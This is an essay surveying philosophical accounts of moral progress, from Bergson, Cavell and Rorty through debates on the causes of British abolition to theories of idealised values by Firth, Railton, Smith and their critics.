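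People can also use the language of creation for a closed purpose. In August 1914 Bergson described the war against Germany as a struggle of civilisation against barbarism. Sinclair argues in *Ethics, Religion, Politics* that the emphasis on will in Bergson's philosophy of creation made it possible to mobilise that philosophy for the war. A movement's claim to speak for humanity is therefore weak evidence that it is open, and how it treats people outside it is better evidence.

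*Henri Bergson's Open Society* (2023) argues that Bergson's open society, which would include all of humanity, is already present within closed societies rather than a distant utopia. On this reading, people can achieve openness now, in the moment of mystical experience. Bergson also said that an open person's attitude, which might extend to animals and plants, can't be defined by listing what she loves. Openness is then a way of treating others rather than a final state of the world. Even after a society has admitted everyone, its members can still discover that they have been treating some of them badly. Bergson also didn't think that history guarantees a good outcome. *Morality and the Philosophy of Life*, an essay on Bergson and the earlier French philosopher Guyau, stresses Bergson's idea that modern humanity has to decide whether it wishes to go on living.

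### Cavell's next self

The American philosopher Stanley Cavell was more interested in how one person comes to want a better life. He took the idea that each of us has an "unattained but attainable self" from the nineteenth-century essayist Ralph Waldo Emerson. According to Mougán's *Moral Perfectionism* (2009), Cavell sees life as an endless journey in which a person tries to reach a next self, not necessarily the best one.

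Cavell discusses Nora, the wife in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband treats her as a charming child, and by the standards of their society he has done nothing wrong. She has no accepted principle to cite against him, and he can answer everything she says. At first she has only a sense that she can't go on living like this and must find out whether she or society is right. When she leaves, she has no clear idea of what her new life will be.

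Nora's ideal comes from her dissatisfaction with her present self and a glimpse of someone she could become. Other people can provide the glimpse. Emerson thought that readers recognise their own rejected thoughts in works of genius. So the ideal is at least partly her own, even if everyone she knows condemns it.

Green traced people's dissatisfaction to an ideal that no achievement could satisfy. On Mougán's account, Cavell thinks a person can fully reach her next self, and she continues only because she then sees further selves to reach. Cavell also denies that there is a true self underneath, waiting to develop. If he is right, his view has no hidden final end. Mougán opens his article with Cavafy's poem "Ithaca", about a traveller who would never have set out without the island, though he can gain nothing more from it. The poem fits Kant better than Cavell, because the traveller needed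 a destination, even if only to start.

It is less clear what makes the next self better rather than just different. A man who leaves his wife and small children to become a painter may feel exactly as Nora does. He may have found a life that suits him, but that doesn't settle whether he should have left. Cavell did not offer perfectionism as a complete theory of what people owe one another, so he can agree that the man needs to think about his children as well as himself. Nora has children too, which is one reason audiences still argue about her.

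Mougán tries to supply the missing standard from Dewey. He says a better life makes a person more open to others, more able to cooperate and more sensitive to what each situation requires. Naoko Saito, whose book Ralston reviews, instead uses Emerson to explain how growth in Dewey's sense can lack a final end without being growth in just any direction. These additions would count against the painter if he had stopped caring what became of his family. But they are moral standards in their own right and don't follow from the idea of a next self alone.

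A person can also go wrong by having no next self to aim for. Mougán reports Cavell's warning that complacent citizens endanger democracy. People who are satisfied with themselves have no reason to listen to someone like Nora, whose complaint doesn't yet fit any principle they recognise.

### Rorty's wider "we"

Richard Rorty thought moral progress was real and consisted in wider solidarity. People make progress when differences of tribe, religion and race come to seem unimportant to them compared with the fact that others can also suffer pain and humiliation. He thought they learn this mainly from novelists, journalists and others who describe strangers in a new way, as Harriet Beecher Stowe described slaves in *Uncle Tom's Cabin*. He called this "sentimental education" and did not think it involved discovering a truth about human nature. Jamieson finds such an account more plausible than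 one that attributes moral progress to reason.

Rorty thought that an ideal has no authority beyond the people it persuades. He accepted that he spoke as a member of a liberal culture that considers cruelty the worst thing people do, and that he could not prove cruelty is the worst thing to someone who disagreed. His ideal also has no final stage. Even if a society extended its solidarity to every human being, new descriptions could still reveal humiliations that nobody had noticed.

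Critics object that Rorty can't tell insight from persuasion. In October 1990 a Kuwaiti girl told members of the US Congress that Iraqi soldiers had taken babies out of incubators and left them to die. Her story made many Americans feel for people they had hardly thought about before. It later came out that she was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador and that a public relations firm had helped arrange her testimony, and investigators found no good evidence for her claim. If progress were just wider sympathy produced by a new description, her story would have counted as progress.

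Rorty could reply that the incubator story was false in the ordinary sense, and that a free press exposed it. He cared a great deal about the difference between persuading people in open discussion and deceiving or forcing them. This reply suggests a test he could accept, which is that a new description is more likely to contain an insight if its effect survives further information about the people it describes and about whoever is describing them. People who learned how the incubator story came about had good reason to withdraw their response to it, while readers who checked Stowe's novel against what former slaves said about their own lives had reason to feel more strongly.

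The test helps less when nobody has said anything false. Some campaigners describe an embryo as an unborn child. Others describe a woman who must continue a pregnancy as someone the law compels to lend her body to another. Both groups ask listeners to sympathise with someone they may have overlooked, and either description may still move people who know all the biology. Rorty's advice to widen our solidarity supports both. To choose between them, we need to argue about what embryos are and what a pregnant woman owes to one, because a more moving story on either side won't settle those questions.

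## What explains moral progress

Most new ideals never win many supporters. Historians can ask why one succeeded, and philosophers can ask whether its success was an improvement, but answering one question need not answer the other. For example, Abraham Lincoln issued the Emancipation Proclamation of 1863 largely to help the Union win the American Civil War. The proclamation raised the morale of Union troops and weakened the South by encouraging slaves to escape. Even if winning the war had been Lincoln's only motive, freeing the slaves would still have been an improvement.

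In the *Introduction* to *Ideology and Revolution*, Buchanan (2025) separates explaining moral change from evaluating it. In one part of his theory, he explains how struggles over power change morality and institutions, without judging whether the changes are good. In another, he evaluates the changes, mainly by whether they reduce domination. He assesses them as "improvements from where we are now" rather than against an ideal state.

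Other philosophers connect the question of why a moral change happened with the question of whether it was an improvement. Some moral realists think that slavery ended partly because it was unjust, so an explanation of its end should include that moral judgement. Some pragmatists think that how a change came about can be evidence that it was an improvement.

### Abolition in Britain and its colonies

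In 1772 an English court ruled that James Somerset's owner could not force him onto a ship to be sold in Jamaica. A committee to abolish the slave trade formed in London in 1787, and in 1792 the House of Commons voted to end the trade gradually. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and in 1833 passed a law to end slavery in most of the colonies. The law gave slave owners £20 million in compensation and the slaves nothing. Most of the slaves had to go on working for their former owners until 1838. Anthis and Anthis (2017), in *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement*, ask what led the government to pass the laws of 1807 and 1833. Historians and philosophers have proposed several causes.

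The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, argues that the campaign began in the late 1780s because of the American Revolution and its aftermath. The quarrel with the colonies had made slavery a political embarrassment. In 1775 Samuel Johnson asked why the loudest "yelps for liberty" came from slave drivers, and Americans could reply that British ships supplied the slaves.

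Others emphasise economics. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery when its Caribbean colonies became less valuable, though later historians replied that the slave trade was still thriving when Parliament banned it. *Explaining historical moral convergence* (Hopster 2019) reports a different economic argument by Nigel Pleasants. He argues that people had questioned the morality of slavery long before the campaign against it gained momentum, but that the campaign could succeed only when wage labour offered a competitive alternative.

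Anthony Appiah also thinks many people believed the slave trade was wrong before they acted against it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that feelings of collective honour and shame finally moved them to act, and that the same feelings later moved people to act against footbinding in China.

The slaves also put pressure on the government. In 1791 slaves in the French colony of Saint-Domingue began the revolution that created Haiti, and tens of thousands of slaves rebelled in Jamaica at the end of 1831, less than two years before Parliament voted to end slavery.

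These explanations conflict less than they seem to. Buchanan points out that two theories compete only if they name different causes of the same thing at the same level. The American war may explain why a committee met in 1787 rather than 1750. Wage labour may explain why Parliament could imagine managing without slaves, and the Jamaican revolt may explain why Parliament acted in 1833 rather than ten years later.

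Brown thinks abolition might never have happened. According to notes on his interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, his reason is that people questioned slavery in many civilisations, but only one lasting movement against it ever started. If abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several independent movements. The lack of others is good evidence that abolition was unlikely in most earlier societies, but weaker evidence about industrial societies, because the British movement spread so widely that we can't know whether others would have started without it.

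### Huemer's inference from the liberal trend

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Michael Huemer (2016) argues that explanations like these leave out an important reason why values have become more liberal over many centuries, which is that liberal values are correct. By "liberal" he means recognising that people are moral equals, respecting the dignity of individuals, and opposing gratuitous coercion and violence. He defends moral realism and claims that people already know some objective moral truths.

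His evidence covers many kinds of change. The murder rate in Europe has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, but about half were when he wrote. Slavery is now illegal everywhere, governments in most of the world have abolished torture, and women have gained the vote. In 1804 the American vice president killed a former treasury secretary in a duel over an insult, which would be unthinkable today.

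Huemer considers several explanations that don't assume any values are correct. Genetic change is too slow to explain the trend. Racial segregation in the United States, for example, collapsed in the 1960s. A genetic tendency to become liberal when rich and safe doesn't fit the aristocrats of the past, who were rich and fairly safe but oppressed everyone else. Culture explains why a child born today learns that slavery is wrong, but not why the culture changed. Industrialisation might have made slavery unprofitable, but votes for women, the decline of torture and the end of empires would need separate explanations. Huemer finds it hard to believe that so many unrelated causes all happened to push in the same direction.

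Huemer compares morality with science. Early societies had very different beliefs about how the earth was formed, and people gave them up when they learned better. In morality too, Huemer thinks, some people are slightly less biased than their neighbours, and their views are slightly better as a result. John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Once people had accepted his view, a later generation could extend that tolerance to atheists. Huemer adds that reformers tend to win because they reason better and often have influential jobs.

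One proposed explanation of how slavery's injustice could help to end it, without acting as a physical force, is that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time. Since slavery is seriously unjust, people were likely to recognise its injustice eventually. They were then likely to abolish it, because people tend to abolish practices they regard as seriously unjust.

The conclusion follows, but the argument depends almost entirely on the claim that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate. Influential and educated people can also spread errors. In the early twentieth century many doctors, professors and writers supported eugenics, and governments in the United States and Scandinavia sterilised people they considered unfit. Huemer could answer that most people later rejected eugenics, so moral beliefs did become more accurate in the end. But he needs a reason, beyond the accuracy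 of the later belief, to think that the later change was typical and the earlier one was not.

### Wealth, trade and borrowed ideas

Hopster accepts that there has been a liberal trend, though he thinks it weaker than Huemer suggests, and argues that we can explain it better without objective moral truths. He begins with Huemer's point about coincidence. If ten pupils work separately and give the same answer to a hard question, their agreement is some evidence that the answer is right, but if nine copied from the tenth, the copied answers add no evidence.

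Moral change has involved a lot of copying. Campaigners for women's rights used arguments and tactics from campaigns against slavery and racism, and India's independence movement inspired many others. Countries also pressured one another. They negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 through the United Nations, after a war that had shown what a violently racist government could do, so they did not each arrive at it independently.

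Many countries also became richer, healthier and better educated at about the same time. They traded more and had to deal with people of different ethnicities, so they faced similar problems and often found similar solutions. None of this requires a hidden moral truth that each country discovered for itself.

This weakens Huemer's argument considerably. But copying doesn't explain why people copied these ideas rather than others, as Hopster admits. He suggests that one cause was people's wish to be consistent. Someone who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat may feel obliged to find a relevant difference or change her mind. But she could also become consistent by deciding that dog fighting is acceptable, and an employer who treats his workers better than his slaves could do so by treating everyone badly. Something else has to explain why people so often resolved the inconsistency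 in favour of better treatment.

Hopster answers that people also learned from history which norms lead to human flourishing and which to suffering. A realist can agree and say that this is how people discover moral truths. The two sides then disagree about whether the badness of suffering is a further fact or depends on human attitudes, and the history of abolition can't settle that.

Pleasants's evidence doesn't refute realism either, although Hopster thinks it fits his own view better. People may know that a practice is wrong and still keep it because they think they can't live without it. Huemer should therefore say that people tend to abolish practices they regard as seriously unjust *when they see a workable alternative*. Moral knowledge is then only part of the explanation, but a modest realist doesn't need to claim more than that.

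### How protest exposes bias

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives much of the credit for abolition to protest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her view that people with unaccountable power tend to become morally blind. Good arguments alone seldom change their minds, because such people can find excuses for what they already do. Social movements, and sometimes violent resistance, can unsettle accepted norms enough to make people reconsider them.

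She uses the example of John Newton, who captained slave ships and later wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace". The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* says that Newton was deeply religious but had no scruples about the slave trade, and looked back on it with horror only when the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge it seriously. He gave up the sea in 1754 and published his pamphlet against the trade in 1788. He had known for more than thirty years what happened on slave ships, so new information about them can't explain why he changed his mind.

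A powerful person's bias can persist because he silences or dismisses the people who could correct it. A planter punishes slaves who complain, so he hears few complaints and concludes that his slaves are content. If someone writes a pamphlet disputing this, he can dismiss the writer as a stranger who knows nothing about plantations. He can't easily dismiss thousands of slaves that way when they stop work and burn the cane fields. The revolt removes one of his excuses, though it doesn't prove that slavery is wrong.

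Protesters can also be on the wrong side. In 1957 white crowds in Little Rock, Arkansas, tried to stop nine black pupils from attending a school. Anderson's account can distinguish their protest from that of the slaves. The slaves revealed wishes that their owners had suppressed or ignored, whereas politicians in Arkansas already knew what white voters wanted and had been giving it to them for decades, while overlooking what the black pupils wanted.

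Anderson (2023) argues in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* that we can judge a change in moral norms by how it came about, without assuming our preferred answer. If people changed their norms through learning, we have reason to think the new norms are better. She describes two ways of learning, by reducing bias and by trying out new ways of living.

In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) applies the second to Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, which all experimented with free labour after slavery. By disputing the terms of their work, the freed people helped change what others understood by freedom. In Jamaica, many left the plantations to grow food on small plots, and sugar production fell. Planters thought the experiment was failing, but a family that now had its own land and could decide when to work might have thought it a great success.

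Anderson says that everyone affected should help design such experiments and interpret their results, because this makes it easier to correct systematic bias. She is right that the freed people knew things about plantation work that nobody else did. But a planter who learned this might still care only about sugar, so her method, like Dewey's, also needs a moral premise, such as "everyone's life matters".

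Buchanan also treats conflict as a cause of moral change, but he says more about how the weaker side wins. People who resist a powerful group need allies, and moral claims help recruit them. To strengthen their coalition, they may admit people they had previously ignored, who then gain a say in what the movement demands. Buchanan doesn't think the struggle is bound to end well, because the powerful can use the same methods to defend themselves and revolutionaries can replace one oppressive regime with another.

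Successful reform can improve people's judgement. If a movement wins freedom of speech, for example, people can expose false beliefs that supported the old regime, which makes further reforms easier. Buchanan concludes that people in such societies have better grounds for their judgements about progress. They don't need a particular goal to benefit, because anyone trying to find out what is wrong with a society will do better if its victims can speak.

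### When moral concern widens

Abolitionists' success depended on people being able to care about distant strangers. Some writers think that evolution has left people with very limited concern for outsiders, because early human groups had to compete for scarce resources. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buchanan and Powell reply that early groups also traded, intermarried and formed alliances, so natural selection favoured people who could respond to outsiders in different ways depending on their circumstances.

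Some kinds of water flea grow protective spikes when they detect predators, but save the energy when they don't. Buchanan and Powell think people are similarly more likely to exclude outsiders when life is dangerous or they believe it is. When people are reasonably safe and comfortable, new moral norms, better reasoning and practice in seeing things from others' point of view can widen their concern. In their view, this has happened twice on a very large scale, when people extended human rights to all human beings and when they began to give moral consideration to animals.

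People's moral concern depends on how much danger they believe they face, as well as on how much they actually face. A politician who persuades a safe and prosperous country that foreigners bring crime and disease may narrow its people's concern without making anyone's life more dangerous. Safety is also not enough to make people generous, since many Caribbean planters kept slaves while living in comfort in England, far from any revolt. Buchanan and Powell's conditions help to explain why moral concern could widen in eighteenth-century Britain, but to explain why it did, we also need to consider what the campaigners and the slaves did.

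Buchanan and Powell explain moral progress using only a flexible human capacity and the conditions in which people use it more widely, without referring to a moral goal. Green, by contrast, thought that concern had widened because people had the idea of an absolute good, and Kitcher thinks that morality began as a remedy for failures of altruism.

### Sauer's teleology without goals

In *Moral Teleology* (2023), Hanno Sauer argues that history is biased towards moral improvement. He calls this teleology, but he does not think that history has an end-state, that anyone guides it, or that progress is guaranteed.

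Moral codes can tend to improve even if there is no best code for them to reach. Suppose that moral codes are scored on a scale with no upper limit, and that in each generation a society's code has a 55 per cent chance of gaining one point and a 45 per cent chance of losing one. After a hundred generations, the code will have gained 10 points on average, but about 13 per cent of such societies will have a lower score than they started with.

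Sauer thinks the bias comes from how people pass on their culture. Each generation copies the norms of the one before, with some changes. Many changes are random, but people are more likely to keep the ones that make their lives better. They can also move to societies that treat them better, or copy those societies' rules.

Sauer's example is the law of the German city of Magdeburg. From the tenth century, the city gradually developed its own rules for government, guilds and crime, and more than 80 other cities copied them over the following centuries. Under these rules, a father was no longer responsible for a murder his son committed. It is fairer to punish only the murderer, and Sauer thinks it also deters murder better, since murderers can't leave their relatives to bear the punishment. So cities had a practical reason to adopt a rule that was also morally better.

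People don't have to understand the rules they copy. Sauer compares moral rules with the way Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon prepare manioc, a root that contains cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash it, then leave part of it for two days before baking. The poison acts so slowly that people can't easily tell what each step is for, and someone who skipped a step to save time might harm her family for years without knowing why. Sauer concludes that moral progress partly depends on conformity and deference, which we usually consider faults. But people who copy without asking questions will preserve bad rules too.

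Slavery is a difficult case for Sauer's theory. It lasted for thousands of years, and slaves could not move to a city with better laws. The freedom to leave puts the least pressure on a society to treat better the people it treats worst. Sauer could point to social movements, another of his causes of progress, but these movements have to overcome resistance from the people who benefit from the old rules.

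Sauer admits that there was little or no moral progress for most of human history, but he says the same is true of economic growth and science, which were slow for a very long time and then accelerated. He expects moral progress to come in bursts, each of which may end in decline. This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test. Sauer says that without a bias toward progress, we would expect history to drift at random between improvement, stagnation and decline. If most of the evidence for a bias comes from the last few centuries, and the changes in those centuries influenced one another, we have closer to one observation than a hundred. We can be much surer that abolition was an improvement than that history tends to produce such improvements.

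Sauer also rejects Huemer's realism. He thinks that people in different cultures and periods have agreed on the basic values, so there has been no convergence for moral truths to explain. But he expects successful societies to become more alike, and he cites Huemer on how well the liberal changes fit together. He can hold both views by saying that people shared the basic values all along and converged only on the rules and institutions that serve them. That seems plausible for the value of cooperation, but less so for the equality of all human beings, which many societies denied.

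### Whether judgements of progress are smug

When we call abolition progress, we judge it by today's standards. Critics say this makes the judgement circular, because the present will always look best by its own standards. They find Sauer's theory especially smug, since it seems to imply that we are better than our ancestors and that history was leading up to us.

Sauer answers that every subject has this problem. When we say that modern medicine is better than medieval medicine, we also use the standards we have now. He then imagines a society of chess players who wake up one day playing poker. It would be arbitrary for them to call chess inferior just because they had switched.

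But suppose chess suited only some of them, and the others began to demand rules more like poker's. The society tried a few, then a few more, and the new game worked well for more people. Neighbouring societies that played backgammon copied some of the rules and liked them too. The players now have a reason to prefer the new game, because they reached it by learning from experience.

The society that valued order more with every step shows that gradual change isn't enough for moral progress. The chess players' story is convincing because the new rules worked for more people and others freely copied them. These facts give us a reason to approve of the change only if we think it matters how well the rules work for everyone. Sauer's answer therefore shows that our standards need not be arbitrary, but it doesn't show that we can judge without standards.

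Another, simpler reply to the charge of smugness is that we often fail to meet our own standards. People who think that animal suffering matters have to admit that factory farming has made the present worse than 1800 in at least one important way. So using our own standards to compare the present with the past does not make the present best by definition.

### Nagel's two kinds of progress

Even if our standards are right, people in the past may not have been able to know them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Nagel distinguished two kinds of moral progress in a 2023 account. In one, people discover reasons that were always there, and in the other, they come to see reasons that nobody could have grasped before certain ideas and institutions had developed.

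Nagel counts the end of slavery as a discovery. A slave owner in 1700 could feel indignant when someone mistreated him, recognise that others had the same reason to object when he mistreated them, and feel guilty about it. These ordinary capacities were enough for him to see that it was wrong to hold other people under his absolute control.

Nagel's examples of the other kind are freedom of expression and freedom of religion. To understand the reasons for these, people needed a modern idea of what makes a government legitimate and of how independent individuals should be from the state. Nagel thinks people living under feudalism could not have acquired these ideas just by reasoning well, or even by using their imagination. So not all progress fits Peter Singer's explanation, in which people increasingly recognize one timeless principle, that everyone's interests count equally, and apply it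 to more cases.

Abolition seems to involve both kinds of progress. Anyone willing to listen could always have heard the slaves' objections. But knowing that nobody should own another person doesn't settle questions about what a free worker is owed, such as whether she may leave her job, refuse certain tasks or form a trade union. People worked out some of the answers only after slavery had ended, in disputes like those Anderson describes.

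Nagel's distinction affects how much we should blame people in the past, and it may also affect whether a completed morality could have existed in their time. If the reasons for religious freedom already existed in 1200, a complete account of morality would have included them, though nobody could have understood it. If those reasons arose later, a complete account in 1200 would have left them out, and someone would have had to add them later.

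A realist could avoid this by making the truths conditional. "If there is a modern state, it should tolerate different religions" might have been true in 1200, and so might "if there are cars, drivers should stop for pedestrians." But this seems less natural when new institutions change people's values as well as the circumstances in which they apply them.

### Moral truths without a finished system

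Realists can therefore disagree about whether there has always been a completed morality. They can also say that slavery was worse than the free labour that replaced it without claiming to know what a completed morality would be. Huemer denies that we know "the precise or complete moral truth", but he thinks we know some things people should not do, such as keeping slaves or torturing suspects to get confessions.

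Realism might still seem to require that a completed morality exist. If there are moral truths, we can imagine a list of all of them that nobody would need to revise or add to. If Nagel's second kind of progress creates new truths, we might need a different list for each period. If some pairs of societies can't be ranked, a list could include that fact.

But realism doesn't need such a list to make any particular comparison true. Slavery is worse than free labour because of what each does to people, just as the ranking of Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley depends only on their heights. The comparison would still be true if some unrelated question, such as how much we owe people who will live in a thousand years, had no answer.

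A realist might object that moral considerations affect one another, so we can't be sure of any comparison until we know all of them. This is a reasonable worry when there are serious considerations on both sides. A law that limits working hours protects tired workers but stops some people from earning money they need, and a consideration we have overlooked might decide the matter. It is much harder to think of a consideration that would make it better to buy and sell human beings. Even if there is one, it would have to concern slavery or its alternatives, so we could take account of it without knowing the rest of morality.

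Huemer's claim that beliefs become more accurate doesn't require a finished system either. If persecuting religious minorities and persecuting atheists are both wrong, then people who approve of both hold two mistaken beliefs. Locke's followers, who still approve of persecuting atheists, hold one, and a later generation that rejects both holds none.

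## Whether a person's idealised values need a final state

Moral realists think that slavery would have been wrong even if everyone had approved of it. Other philosophers think that value depends on what people care about, but they still want to allow for mistakes. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Marrying him would not be good for her, even though she wants to. So these philosophers appeal to idealised values, which are what a person would value under improved conditions, such as full information and clear reasoning.

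This seems to bring back the perfect case in another form, with a perfect judge in place of a perfect society. What is good for people depends on what that judge would want after learning everything. If nobody could finish learning, or if people could reach several different final states, it would be unclear whether anything was good.

### Three kinds of judge

The American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is right if any "ideal observer" would approve of it. According to a summary from EPFL, a Swiss university, such an observer knows every nonmoral fact, perceives everything, is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise normal. Firth left out moral facts because including them would make the theory circular. Kawall stresses that on theories like this the observer's approval makes the act right, rather than reflecting a rightness that was already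 there.

Peter Railton's theory is about what is good for a particular person, as opposed to what is morally right. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, calls the actual person A and an improved version of him A+. His definition goes like this:

1. A+ is the person A would become if he had unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, and no faults in reasoning about means to ends.
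2. A+ considers what he would want A to want, or to seek, if he were to find himself in A's condition and circumstances.
3. The facts about A and his circumstances that A+ would rely on in answering give A an objective interest.
4. X is good for A if and only if X would satisfy an objective interest of A.

Railton sums this up as "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing". His example is Lonnie, who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the version of Lonnie who knows this, would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

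Railton asks what A+ would want for A because the two may need different things. A+ already has all the information, so he wants no more for himself, but A may badly need some. Railton also thinks that Lonnie's dehydration, not Lonnie-Plus's opinion, makes it true that Lonnie needs fluids. A+ is therefore more like a good doctor than like Firth's observer.

Michael Smith made the stronger claim, in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, that people have reasons for action only if all fully rational people would converge on the same desires. *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel 1999) explains that a fully rational person, in Smith's sense, has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, deliberates correctly, is free from conditions such as depression, and cares about having desires that are coherent and justified.

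In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) recalls why he required rational people's desires to converge. People can have perfectly coherent desires that nobody else shares, and if such desires determined what was desirable, morality would not be objective. He did not expect everyone to have the same tastes, which he treated as part of a person's circumstances. He claimed only that rational people would want the same things for themselves in the same circumstances. Smith preferred beer to wine, for example, but he could agree that a good wine bar would give him a reason to go there if he preferred wine.

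### What these theories assume about the end

A theory of this kind may assume that idealisation stops, that the order in which a person learns things makes no difference, or that the result settles every question. Each assumption could be true without the others. A person might finish learning, but with different values than she would have had if she had started with different facts. She might get closer to the same values whatever order she learned things in, but never reach them. Or she might finish with the same values whatever the order, and still be unable to choose between two careers.

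Firth's ideal observer and Railton's A+ are both in a final state, because they have no facts left to learn. Firth's theory also requires all ideal observers to react alike, although "otherwise normal" people differ a good deal in temperament. Smith's claim that fully rational people would converge on the same desires implies that neither their starting points nor the order in which they revise their desires affects the result. If order did matter, one person could reach two different sets of desires, both fully rational, and she would then disagree with another version of herself as well as with other people.

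Railton is more careful, accepting in a footnote that A+ may find several sets of wants equally appealing, which would make several options equally good. But some options, such as a life as a teacher and a life as a potter, may be unranked rather than tied. This need not worry Railton much, since A+ can leave those two lives unranked and still rank both above prison.

In the same footnote, Railton considers whether A+ is definite enough to have particular desires. He points out that we often know how a person's desires would change if one belief changed. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A large change in belief can consist of many small ones, so perhaps we could get from A to A+ one belief at a time. Railton admits that this depends on "a big 'if'", namely that the order of the changes does not matter in the end.

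One comparison can stay settled while a person's other values keep changing, so Lonnie doesn't need to wait for A+ to reach a final state. Once he knows that he is dehydrated and what milk does, he could learn all of musical theory and the history of Portugal without gaining any reason to go back to milk, though his musical tastes might never stop changing.

### One adviser for every possible life

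A+ has to compare all the lives that A could lead, and knowing a list of facts about them is not enough. Someone can know that monks get up at three in the morning and own nothing without understanding why anyone would want to live like that. Rosati (1995) calls A+ and similar judges "Ideal Advisors", and argues that no one could understand lives as different as a religious one and a secular one from a single point of view.

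In a review of her article, Norlin (1995) compares this with choosing an ice cream. A person can try liquorice and then peach without becoming someone else. But to fully appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others, or a life of resolute obtuseness, she would already have to be a certain kind of person. An adviser who could appreciate both lives would have to change so completely from one to the other that she would have no character of her own on which to base a preference.

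Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, also concluded that the approach is unworkable. One of his reasons, which Murphy (1999) quotes, is that these theories remove limitations that help to shape "our capacity to value". A scientist, for example, may love finding things out, but her A+ knows everything and has nothing left to find out, so it isn't obvious that A+ is the best judge of a life spent on research.

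A defender could suggest that the adviser live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and remember them all at the end. But she then has to weigh the monk's peace against the gambler's excitement, and we need to know whether she does so with the monk's temperament, the gambler's or some other.

Norlin doubts that Rosati has shown an Ideal Advisor to be impossible. A good novelist can enter the minds of a saint and a cynic and still have her own opinions of both. This suggests that one person can understand very different lives well enough to compare them. But she probably can't understand all of them completely, and Ideal Advisor theories require complete understanding.

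Rosati's other objection is that people may not care what their advisers want. In Norlin's example, a person who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her wants her to. Railton can answer this, because A+ considers what to want in A's place, where chocolate tastes horrible. Norlin's harder case is someone who has no empathy and freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how the friends feel, and may then want her to stop, but she may ask why that should matter to her. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu 1997) defends full-information accounts by counting people's personal ideals as part of what motivates them. If the woman in Norlin's second case would like to be kinder, her adviser is appealing to something she cares about, but if she has no such ideal, Rosati's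 objection still applies.

### The same facts in two orders

Clara is a nurse deciding whether to work abroad for a medical charity or stay near her ill father. At first she cares equally about helping strangers and about her family, so we can give each 50 points out of 100. She then learns in vivid detail that the charity's clinic would treat thousands of people who have no other care, and that her father would be very lonely without her.

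How much each fact affects her depends on what she cares about when she learns it. A fact moves her 20 points toward the thing it concerns if she already cares about that thing at least as much as the alternative, and only 10 points if she cares about it less.

| Order of learning | Start (strangers, family) | After one fact | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, then father | (50, 50) | (70, 30) | (60, 40) |
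| Father, then clinic | (50, 50) | (30, 70) | (40, 60) |

If Clara learns about the clinic first, she comes to think of herself as someone strangers need, her father's loneliness seems sad but bearable, and she goes abroad. If she learns about her father first, the clinic seems like good work another nurse could do, and she stays. Either way, she ends up knowing the same facts and has no false beliefs about them. Going over both facts again only widens the difference, to (70, 30) and (30, 70).

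A defender of idealisation could say that this Clara is biased, and that an ideal Clara would give each fact the same force whenever she learned it. If each fact always moved her 20 points, she would finish at (50, 50) in either order. But this removes the effect of order by adding a rule about how facts should affect her. Such a rule is easy to justify for a juror, because she will reach more wrong verdicts if she gives evidence more weight just because she heard it first. That reason doesn't apply to Clara. On the theories we are considering, she has no independent right answer to miss, because her idealised values are supposed to determine it. It also isn't clearly a fault to be moved more by news of what one loves.

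Clara might also learn that the order made a difference. This could make her less sure of herself, but it wouldn't show her which order was better. A transition argument wouldn't help either, since neither version of Clara corrects an error that the other makes.

If one person can end up disagreeing with herself, we have even less reason to expect all rational people to agree. In his 1999 paper, Sobel makes this objection to Smith using Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Someone who dislikes spinach is willing to eat it if she comes to like it, but someone who opposes cruelty doesn't want to be cruel even if she comes to enjoy it. People also have personal ideals that they don't expect others to share. A woman may want to keep dressing well even if she stops caring about clothes, without thinking other people irrational for dressing badly. Smith's full convergence would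 require rational people to agree about which of their preferences are ideals and to have the same ideals.

Sobel also asks why reasons should depend on convergence. On Smith's view, a person who deliberated perfectly and then found that other rational people had different desires would have no reason to do anything. But a preference for chocolate ice cream is arbitrary and still gives a person a reason to choose chocolate. Smith now thinks that the route he took in his book leads to "a dead end". He still believes that morality is objective, but he hopes to show this from what it is to be an agent.

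### Choosing how to idealise

The rule that would have made Clara's order of learning irrelevant is one of many possible rules. Carlsmith (2021) argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that there are many ways to idealise a person and no neutral way to choose among them. He imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She may now think that the book would brainwash her, but if her idealisation includes reading it, she will become an egoist and think that it opened her eyes. She can't decide whether to include the book by asking which result matches her true values, because her true values are supposed to be whatever the right idealisation produces.

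We could try to choose a procedure without referring to anyone's attitudes. Full information is the best candidate, because a fully informed person has nothing left to learn about the world. But full information doesn't settle what she should do when two things she values for their own sake conflict, or how much weight she should give a simple principle that clashes with a strong intuition. We could add that the ideal person is empathetic, imaginative and calm. Carlsmith replies that this would rely on our own values, since the facts alone don't establish that we should trust calm judgments more than heated ones.

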